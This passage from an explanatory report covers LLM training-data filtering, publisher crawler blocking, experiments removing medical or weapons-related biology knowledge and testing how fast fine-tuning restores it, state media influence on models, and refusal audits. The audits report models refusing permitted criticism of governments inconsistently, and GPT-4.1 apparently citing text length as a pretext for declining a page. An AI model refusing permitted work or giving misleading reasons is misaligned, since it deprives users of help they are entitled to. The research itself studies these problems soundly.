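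*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million web addresses, originally meant for universities. Of these, 4.5 million are adult sites, and most of the rest are phishing or malware sites. The list also blocked some blogging platforms and pop culture news sites by mistake. The team found fewer than 100 such errors, but they accounted for a significant share of the text that the list removed. The team restored these sites by hand, but inspected only addresses with more than 4,000 matching pages, so a small site listed by mistake would have stayed blocked. The list matched 0.73% of pages in that test, and the UT1 lookup in *FLUX* removed 0.26% of tokens.

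Some quality filters take reputation into account indirectly. LLaMA's filter favoured text resembling the pages that Wikipedia cites, and Wikipedia's editors choose citations partly by how reliable they consider the source. But the filter scores wording rather than the site's name, so a fringe site written like a newspaper can pass.

*CRED-1* (2026), a dataset for warning people about unreliable websites, could serve as a direct reputation filter. It merges 825 domains from one list, with labels such as "fake", "bias", "conspiracy" and "satire", with 2,040 that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check scored low on factual reporting. After removing duplicates it has 2,672 domains, and where the two lists disagree it keeps the worse label. A developer could add it to a pipeline in an afternoon. The filter would then exclude sites for being unacceptable as well as for being false, since a biased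 site is not necessarily wrong, and it would remove every accurate page on a listed site. None of the pipelines described here includes such a list. China's technical standard, which sets a 5% limit on forbidden text in a source, is closer to a reputation filter than they are.

### When publishers block the crawlers

Publishers' own choices have a better documented effect, in the opposite direction. *How many news websites block AI crawlers?* reports that by the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, ranging from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* reports that 60 of 70 large publishers restricted AI crawlers by name, but all 70 allowed Google's search crawler at least some access.

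Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, classified by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable share had been 23% in September 2023.

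Robots.txt files may exaggerate the difference between reputable and misinformation sites. Some sites also block crawlers by refusing to send the page. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. Under the name of an older Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

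Politically neutral sites appear to block GPTBot more often than sites on the left or right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of the outlets Media Bias/Fact Check calls neutral blocked it, against 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The gap between left and right is less certain, because it disappeared when they classified about 15,000 sites by which party's registered voters had shared them on Twitter. By that measure, 18.5% of balanced sites blocked the crawler, against about 7% at each end.

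As one would expect, the training text has shifted toward partisan sites and away from outlets with high factual ratings. In FineWeb, a widely used English collection drawn from Common Crawl, highly partisan sites supplied 27.7% of the tokens from sites with a known audience leaning in 2020, and 31.0% in 2025. The share from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused these shifts, and their discussion section gives much larger increases for partisan sites over a different period, so the size of the change is uncertain. They found no fall in FineWeb's educational quality.

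Publishers' blocks on crawlers could leave a model with plenty of partisan text about a disputed claim, such as a laboratory escape, and less from the newspapers that checked what each side said. The effect should be weaker for old disputes than for those that began in 2025, because Common Crawl's archive still holds pages about the old ones that it collected before publishers objected. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb's educational subset came from domains that now bar Common Crawl's crawler from those pages.

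Many ordinary sites opt out of AI training through defaults that their owners didn't set. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in five Central European national domains in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. On the Czech list, defaults set by shop platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs. Lawenda also found that lists of sites taken from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, because they leave out sites that block its crawler. The filter audits all start from Common Crawl too, so they can't measure the text it never collected.

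### Why developers filter anyway

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that in a standard open pipeline, rules for cleaning up web pages left 13% of the original text, and removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier reduced that to 2.1%. Most of the removed text is junk that would use up expensive computing time, although the paper found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" when such text stayed in.

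Safety is another reason to filter training text. Filtering out a weapon recipe means that nobody has to rely on a guardrail to stop the model from repeating it, and filtering out abuse gives the model fewer examples to imitate. The filters also miss much of the material they are meant to remove. In the June 2026 audit, MD-Judge marked as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that had passed all four filters. An advocate of filtering can fairly conclude that developers should improve their filters rather than use fewer of them.

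Better filters would have to separate a text's subject from its purpose. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) criticizes earlier detection methods for concentrating on short texts and a few kinds of harm, and for neglecting differences of intent and severity. A history of a massacre and a call for another share much of their vocabulary, so telling them apart takes a classifier that processes the whole passage. Running such a classifier on billions of pages takes more computation than looking up words.

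Word lists are easier to inspect than classifiers, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. Anyone can read a list, find "sex" on it and predict that the filter will remove a hospital page containing the word. Nobody can read a classifier's weights that way, so a developer who replaces a crude list with an accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes but leaves outsiders less able to find those that remain. Developers could restore most of that ability by publishing the classifier along with samples of what it removed.

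### The missing audit of viewpoints

These studies measure the removal of names, identities and dialects much more than the removal of claims. The closest they come to a count of viewpoints is the 54 political sentences in the June audit, which come from two students' comments. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that quality filters often exclude topics of discussion as well as communities, but this doesn't show whether they remove one side of a topic more than another. A filter that drops half of all pages on vaccine safety could leave the balance of opinion among the rest unchanged or shift it a long way.

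A developer can remove a subject from training text with keywords. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. It used rules designed to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI and most other mentions of it, even though they would also match a lot of unrelated text. The rules flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text, and the paper describes them as probably unsuitable for production models. A company that used similarly broad rules to remove a disputed claim would also lose a lot of unrelated text and most rebuttals of the claim.

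Researchers could check filters for viewpoint bias with existing tools. They might collect a few thousand pages about the laboratory claim, ask readers who disagree about it to label the side each page takes, and run every published filter on the set. If the filters removed 30% of the pages on one side and 10% on the other, that would be direct evidence of a slant, intended or not.

Such an audit would still cover only published filters. Companies use some of these too, as Google did with Perspective for its Gemini models, but they have not published their own word lists, classifiers and cut-off scores, or the documents they removed.

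## What models learn when their training text is changed

Audits show only which documents a filter removes. To learn how the removal affects a model, researchers train several models that are alike except for their training text and compare the results. Each model needs its own training run, so most of these experiments use models much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

### Toxicity and quality filters

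In an early large-scale experiment of this kind, Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and changed one feature of the text at a time: the strength of the toxicity filter or the quality filter, the mix of sources, or the age of the pages. They then tested the models on question answering and measured how often they produced toxic text.

Removing the most toxic documents made models produce less toxic text but do worse on standard tests. Removing low-quality documents improved test results, even though it left less text to learn from, but it also made the models' output more toxic. Books may partly explain this. In one of the collections, they contained much more profanity and sexual content than other sources but also scored well for quality, so a toxicity filter removes some well-edited prose that a quality filter keeps.

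Models also did worse on news, tweets and scientific papers written well before or after their pretraining text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller collection, did not close the gap even when the collection came from the same years as the test material. The effect of the pretraining text's age was small, about a seventh of the effect of fine-tuning on text from the wrong year, but it suggests that later training can't fully make up for what the pretraining text lacked.

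### Removing a technical subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A developer can't recall such a model or safeguard every copy, so the most reliable protection would be for the model never to learn the subject. The team tested the model's knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about related facts that are harmless in themselves, and did not test whether it could help build a weapon.

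Their filter has two stages:

1. **A word list.** A language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document in the training text with fewer than two of these terms passes without further checks, and about 92% do.
2. **A classifier.** A small model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores the ones that the list caught and lets the harmless ones through. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

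The strong filter removes every document the list catches, without using the classifier, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but adds the classifier for a shorter final phase on selected text, where it removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter. The team chose to remove too much rather than too little, so filtering also removed ordinary microbiology texts that used two listed words.

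The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the models trained on filtered text, the team repeated some of the text to reach that total.

The team had to fix the test before comparing the models, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. They removed the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also wrote a harder version in which a model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare the options.

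On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on the repaired multiple-choice version also fell, but less than those of models with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject. The team saw no net loss on tests of common sense, reading, and general knowledge outside biology.

Further training on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of the removed biology. The models also resisted up to about 300 million tokens of training on the removed subject itself, more than ten times what post-training safeguards had withstood. By this test, filtering had kept the knowledge out of the models rather than only suppressing it in their answers.

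However, the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. A web search would therefore restore much of what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a weakness in an open-weight model. They suggest it could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could connect the model to a specialised database only for users it trusts.

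To go beyond filtering, O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models errors. They had another model rewrite the biology documents with false information and mixed the results into the final training phase. This did not suppress the knowledge any better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the documents taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better, and that thousands of unconnected errors did not form a coherent false belief.

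All these results come from models that had no conversational training and were tested on questions with set answers. The models were also weak for their size, because the team stopped training them once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original test.

### Filtering single words

A filter that works on whole documents must either keep a dangerous paragraph in an otherwise harmless page or delete the whole page. A model may need only a little text to learn something. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that picked up some basic French from quotations in a few of the English pages it was trained on.

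Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier used the words on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, since "virus" can mean an illness or a computer program. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

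One study compared token and document filters of different strengths, using models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

Filtering also worked better on larger models. With placeholders, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology after token filtering and about as well in other subjects.

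The same models wrote free-form answers to common health questions, and another model graded them. Token filtering made the answers about ten times less correct according to the paper's text, and up to twenty times according to a figure caption. The model did not usually respond that it lacked the information. One answer began "Dry lips can indeed be a symptom of various conditions, including cancer", and another described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. As with rare facts, false answers like these make the missing knowledge harder to notice.

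Earlier work had raised the concern that a model must know something about a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford report that Longpre and colleagues, among others, had found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford tested this for medicine by training their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model with placeholders declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

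Rathi and Radford think the placeholder model succeeded because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder, because insults use words that also appear in harmless sentences. Their explanation fits another finding, that the filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted the model to discuss one and refuse the other would have less control.

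### How long the ignorance lasts

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether training could do more than leave a subject out. They also used medicine, with models of up to about one billion parameters. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. They then used a method they call suppression, which follows every 50 ordinary training steps with one step in the opposite direction to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

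To measure durability, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many training tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. With document filtering alone, the largest model needed only 0.10 million tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Suppression raised this to 2.09 million. General ability changed little, though performance in biology fell somewhat.

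| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Biology related to weapons | Medicine | Medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion | 1.03 billion |
| Measure of recovery | Answering questions about facts | Predicting medical papers | Predicting medical papers |
| Durability of document filtering | Resisted about 300 million tokens | 1.5 times as many tokens as a post-training method | 0.10 million tokens |
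| Durability of token filtering | Not tested | 13 times as many tokens as the same method | 0.23 million tokens |

The figures for document filtering from O'Brien and colleagues and from Glarou and Jaggi differ by a factor of about 3,000, and much of this gap probably comes from their different measures. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it learns their vocabulary and stock phrases, long before it learns the findings it needs to answer questions about a particular experiment. The studies also differed in subject, filter and model size, and they don't show how much each difference contributed.

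The two medical studies used the same measure but found different results for token filtering. It lasted almost nine times as long as document filtering by Rathi and Radford's figures, and about twice as long in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model.

They also complicate the finding that filtering improves with scale. Rathi and Radford's larger models were further behind unfiltered ones at the end of pretraining, but this wider gap did not make them proportionately harder to retrain. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million for the smallest model to 0.10 million for the largest. Only suppression became much harder to undo as the models grew.

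None of the three papers describes filtering as permanent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a large amount for someone who already has the equipment, but they think suitable text would be harder to obtain. Making the question set and documents they used reportedly cost more than $200,000. Text is hardly an obstacle for most contested claims, because the articles that argue for them are already public. Someone who wanted to restore a disputed opinion to an open-weight model would only have to collect those articles. Users of a company's chatbot can't retrain it, so for them even an easily reversed gap in its knowledge lasts until the next version or a web search.

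### Adding text that a government wrote

Adding text can also change what a model learns. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) examines what happens when a government supplies a large share of the text on a subject. The paper combines six studies, five on China and one comparing 37 other countries. Only one is an experiment on training. Another searches an open training collection for state text, and the other four test whether commercial models behave as expected if state text had influenced them too.

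In the first study, researchers looked for government-written text in CulturaX, an open training collection derived mostly from Common Crawl. They searched its 189 million Chinese documents for long passages whose wording overlapped with about 531,000 articles that Chinese newspapers had printed on central government instructions, or with about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

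Matching documents numbered 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total. The share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, but was close to the average among those about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. Most of the wording had spread to other pages, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect it.

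The paper reports 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio is inflated because it compares wording copied on any site with pages on a single site. When the team searched for wording copied from Wikipedia in the same way, state text was still 12 times as common.

Companies do not publish their training text, so the second study looked for traces of it in the output of commercial models. The team chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of the state articles and gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. A model is unlikely to produce ten specific words by chance, so the state text, or copies of it, was almost certainly in the training data.

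#### The training experiment

The third study is the one that shows cause. The team took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted,
- other articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects and from the same years, and
- a random selection of other Chinese web pages.

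The team then gave every version the same post-training in English and asked each one 144 political questions about China. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. If the new text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have rated the new version's answer as more favourable about 50% of the time.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. Training on the other state-controlled articles or the random web pages also moved the answers in the government's favour, but less. Without these two comparison sets, the shift could be explained simply by training on Chinese text, or on text about Chinese politics.

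When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and called China "a democratic country". The version trained on other state-controlled articles also denied it but described the system as a hybrid.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over to languages that share characters with it, especially Japanese. English answers shifted as well.

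The effect was probably larger than it would be in a commercial model, because Llama 2's training data contained little other Chinese text and the new articles came last. Members of the team wrote in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more, so the result calls for caution. The 80% figure measures only how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

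#### Comparing answers in two languages

Researchers can't retrain ChatGPT, so the fourth study tested it in Chinese and English instead. If Chinese state text affects a model mostly when it answers in Chinese, questions about China should get more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated to hide the original language. They judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is no better than chance.

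The team then repeated the comparison on four models, using AI judges. Larger models had larger gaps: 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

The researchers had written these questions themselves, so the fifth study used real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap remained. The gap also affects more than direct questions. In a sample of political requests from the ChatGPT conversations, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% were for information or an opinion.

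#### Thirty-seven countries

If media control shapes models in this way, the effect should also appear outside China. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. For each country, the team asked roughly 134 questions about its leaders, institutions and political system, in both English and the national language, and compared the results with a press freedom index. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the national-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

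Waight and colleagues checked several other explanations. Patriotism alone would not produce this pattern, since people in free countries also write about their country in their own language. Using Chinese or Spanish for the comparison instead of English gave mostly the same result, so the choice of English does not explain it. The pattern also did not appear for questions about the United States or China, so answers in the languages of less free countries were not simply more favorable to governments in general.

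This is still a correlation, and countries with less press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much text they put online, among other things. Censors also delete criticism while state media publish praise, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The paper acknowledges that each study has other possible explanations, but argues that media control best fits all six together. That argument is reasonable for which way the effect runs. The size of the effect in any commercial model remains unknown, because nobody outside the companies can train the same model without the state text.

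#### The rerun on newer models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, according to Good Authority, and by the time the paper appeared, the companies had retired most of the models it covered. The team therefore repeated the phrase test and the language comparisons on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that the findings held.

*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that the newer models completed more of the phrases from memory. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment. The comparison within each model is more reliable, and it again showed that the models completed state phrases from memory more often than ordinary web text.

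For the 37 countries, *Cross-National Audit* also reports that the original study sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, but the rerun dropped every question that a model refused in either language. This hardly affects GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so its result leaves out about a third of the questions, probably the most sensitive ones.

DeepSeek's model also exposed a limit of comparing answers across languages. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of cases, the smallest gap *Model Audit* highlights, because its English answers already strongly favoured the government. A model with the same slant in every language would appear neutral on this test. The team therefore added *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares different models in the same language.

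### What carries over to contested claims

None of these experiments removed one side of a dispute. The removal studies took out toxic language, medicine or weapons-related biology. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* came closer because it was meant to remove negative portrayals of AI, but it also removed most other mentions of AI.

A technical field is easier to remove from training text than a viewpoint because it has its own vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, but this method can't separate pages arguing for a laboratory escape from pages arguing against one, because both use the same words. Even a classifier that could tell the two sides apart would leave the rebuttals, which repeat the claim to dispute it. GPT-2 learned some French from stray quotations, so a model could probably learn of a well-known claim from the pages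 that reject it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering produced lasting ignorance of scientific facts, whereas in other researchers' experiments, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. They suspect that filtering is effective against *knowledge*, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but not against *propensities*, such as rudeness or a tendency to go along with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge.

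Filtering could remove the evidence for a contested claim while leaving a model able to state the claim. Any model that has learned the words "virus", "escaped" and "laboratory" can combine them, so no filter is likely to stop it from stating that a virus escaped from a laboratory. The evidence consists of precise facts, such as which experiments the laboratory ran and who fell ill and when, and these may appear in relatively few documents. If filtering removed those documents, the model could repeat the claim but not give the reasons for it, so users would see the claim in its weakest form. With the invented sleeping pill Dormavel, such a model might mention a rumour about memory loss but have no information about the follow-up study.

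How readily a model endorses a claim is closer to a propensity, and the Chinese experiment suggests it can shift quickly. A few thousand scripted articles changed how Llama 2 described a political system, while O'Brien and colleagues failed to implant false biology using documents rewritten for that purpose. The models and methods were too different for a direct comparison, but the articles had the advantage of repeating much the same content in much the same words, which the rewritten documents did not.

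Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it

- produces a great deal of text of one kind,
- phrases its main ideas consistently, and
- writes in a language that has little other training text and few speakers elsewhere.

A dispute among English speakers rarely meets the last condition. Thousands of articles on one side of the laboratory question would be a small addition to the English text on the other sides, so the shift should be smaller than in the Llama 2 experiment. The same number of articles would have more effect on a dispute in Icelandic or Georgian, because there is less text in those languages.

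The influence need not come from a dictatorship or be harmful. In a supplement, Waight and colleagues examined public health information on vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries and concluded that institutions other than state media can also influence models. Most people would welcome chatbot answers about vaccines that reflect what health agencies publish. But a model learns from mistaken official statements in the same way as from correct ones, so developers can't count on training to pass on only the agencies' sound advice.

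Removing a false claim from the training text could also make a model worse at correcting it. Suppose a developer deletes every page that mentions the false claim that a vaccine causes infertility, including the rebuttals, and a user then asks the chatbot about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often answered medical questions with fluent nonsense, and the answer about dry lips accepted the suggestion in the question. A model trained without those pages might also accept the claim, or might deny it without being able to explain why. The risk is smaller than in their experiment, because the model would still be trained on the rest of medicine, and a web search could supply the missing studies. Keeping the rebuttals would reduce the risk further, but they repeat the claim, so it would remain in the training text.

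Researchers could test this directly by training one model on ordinary text, another without the pages that argue for a laboratory escape, and a third without an equal number of randomly chosen pages about the virus's origin. The third model would show how much of any change came from having less text on the subject. They could then ask each model how likely the claim is, what evidence supports it and what its critics say. The models would have to be fairly large, because Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters did too badly on exam questions for filtering to make a measurable difference, and a single dispute takes up far less of the web than medicine does.

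## Which requests deployed models refuse

Researchers use output audits to learn which requests commercial models refuse. They send each model a fixed set of requests and classify the answers, without seeing how the company built the model.

### How a refusal audit works

The Oversight Board ran one in March 2026 and published it that July. It wanted to know whether models refuse more often to criticise governments that punish criticism. Meta funds the Board through a trust, and one of the ten models was Meta's, but Meta had no part in the research. The audit went as follows:

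1. **Choose the targets.** The Board picked five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Each had four targets: a high office, a named leader, an institution and the government in general.
2. **Write the requests.** Two of the seven templates asked for criticism, in a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes or no: whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two asked for an argument that violence against the target is justified, and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.
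3. **Repeat them.** The same request can get different answers, so each one went to each model five times. That made 14,000 requests. Technical failures removed 476, leaving 13,524 answers.
4. **Classify the answers.** Reviewers labelled 1,090 answers by hand and used them to build an automatic classifier for each template.
5. **Check for errors.** Pairs of reviewers labelled another 390 answers without seeing the classifier's verdicts. The classifier matched the final human label on 380 of them, and its ten errors fell equally in both directions.

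The Board sent all its requests in English from an address in Australia. It reached the models through cloud services and turned off the services' extra safety filters, so the results apply to the models and not the chatbots built on them. It also defined refusal broadly, counting a limerick that praised its target, or an answer that gave both sides of an opinion question without a yes or no, as a refusal.

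Answers that are neither plain refusals nor full replies are much harder to classify. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025, once through the developer interface and once through the chat website. Two of the researchers compared the answers and saw no difference in restrictiveness for 90 statements with Gemini and 96 with ChatGPT. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which the team used as an automatic judge, rated the website's answer as more restrictive for 78 of the 100 statements with ChatGPT.

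By the human count, the website was stricter in nine comparisons and the developer interface in five, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that the websites are consistently more restrictive. It is uncertain whether audits through developer interfaces, including the Board's, understate how restrictive the models are for ordinary users.

### Criticism of governments

The models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group (confidence interval 2.75 to 27). The interval is wide largely because the comparison covers only ten jurisdictions, regardless of how many answers the Board collected about each.

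The averages also hide large differences between models. The Board gives both rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
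| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, so a company can build a capable model without this pattern. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but at almost the same rate for both groups. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks.

Taiwan does not fit the Board's explanation, because it protects political speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5%, respectively. The models may treat anything close to the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive, including a flyer about Taiwan's own president. If so, some of the refusals about China may also come from a general tendency to avoid the subject and have little to do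 with Chinese law.

The other five templates showed no significant difference in refusals. Models declined 41% of the opinion questions for both groups. They declined 94% of the requests involving violence for the permissive group and 92% for the restrictive group. Individual models were fairly consistent, which suggests that developers had set a general policy. Claude Opus 4.1 usually declined to give an opinion, whereas Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick almost never did. A model can be permissive about one kind of request and strict about another. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, wrote every critical flyer but was among the models most reluctant to give opinions.

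When models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. Much of the second result seems to reflect concern for the user rather than sympathy for autocrats. Of 232 answers against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 133 came with reasoning that mentioned "risk", compared with 18 of 145 for permissive ones. The finding mainly describes models that seldom declined, because they supplied most of these answers.

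Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models that cited a general policy against criticising leaders but applied it only to some leaders. Asked for a flyer against President Erdogan of Turkey, it replied in one run that its refusal "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It refused four of five such requests about Erdogan and four of five about President Lai of Taiwan, but only one of five about Chile's president. A user who asked once, about one leader, could not have discovered this inconsistency.

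Most of the tested models are no longer their makers' newest. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a month before the Board published, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. Google and DeepSeek have released successors to Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The Board's figures show that the problem can occur, but the Board expected newer models and did not present the figures as a verdict on any particular version. Another team could repeat the test on current models fairly cheaply.

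### Does refusing protect the user?

Some of these refusals are defensible. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, and someone who hands out a flyer against him could go to prison. The flyer template began by saying there was a protest in the country, so a model could reasonably treat the user as someone about to join it, despite the Australian address. Models also refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this defence because people hand out flyers in public.

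However, a warning would protect that user at least as well. The model could write the flyer and add a sentence about the law, or explain the law first and ask whether to go on. A refusal takes the decision away from the person who bears the risk, and may not mention the risk at all. Llama 4 Maverick often replied only that it couldn't help. Refusals also affect people who don't face that danger, such as demonstrators in Brisbane protesting against events in China, an example the Oversight Board uses. Exiles whose relatives are within the government's reach know that better than the model does.

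The refusals do not closely match the legal danger. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers against Erdogan, although Turkey enforces such laws. Among the permissive jurisdictions, the Claude models were most cautious about Taiwan. Protecting users may explain part of the 34%, but a model designed for that purpose would have refused different requests.

A company that does business in countries with these laws might also have its model refuse some requests in order to protect itself. Social media companies have faced the same problem for two decades, and the Board points out that some of them block a post only inside the country that bans it. The Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government demands that conflict with human rights law, and to disclose the requests they receive about a model's training or output. It also wants them to look for unintended restrictions in their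 models and to document their safety measures for businesses that build on the models.

The Board's most useful recommendation for readers is that a refusal should state which law, company policy or government request influenced it, and in which jurisdiction. A company can easily do this if it added the restriction itself. But if the model learned the restriction from training text, the company may not know it exists, and would have to run an audit like the Board's before it could notify anyone.

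### Changes over one summer

A single audit covers only one week or month of a model's behavior. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that repeats the same test every two weeks and publishes the results on a website. They asked each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, including 20 that China censors heavily. Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a model is unlikely to refuse because of abusive or slanted wording.

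From July to September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek's chat model refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. It refused about 31% of the pages on topics sensitive in China. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier for harmful text, flagged 2.4% of the pages. It flagged 81.5% of those for violence, including pages about human rights abuses in Turkmenistan and the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

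The drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is consistent with OpenAI's claim that the newer model refuses less, but it came almost entirely from refusals that gave the length of the text as the reason. These made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, both models refused between 1.1% and 1.2% of the pages. Length may sometimes have been a pretext, since GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated hundreds of longer ones. Even so, the drop is weak evidence that GPT-5 had become more open about disputed subjects.

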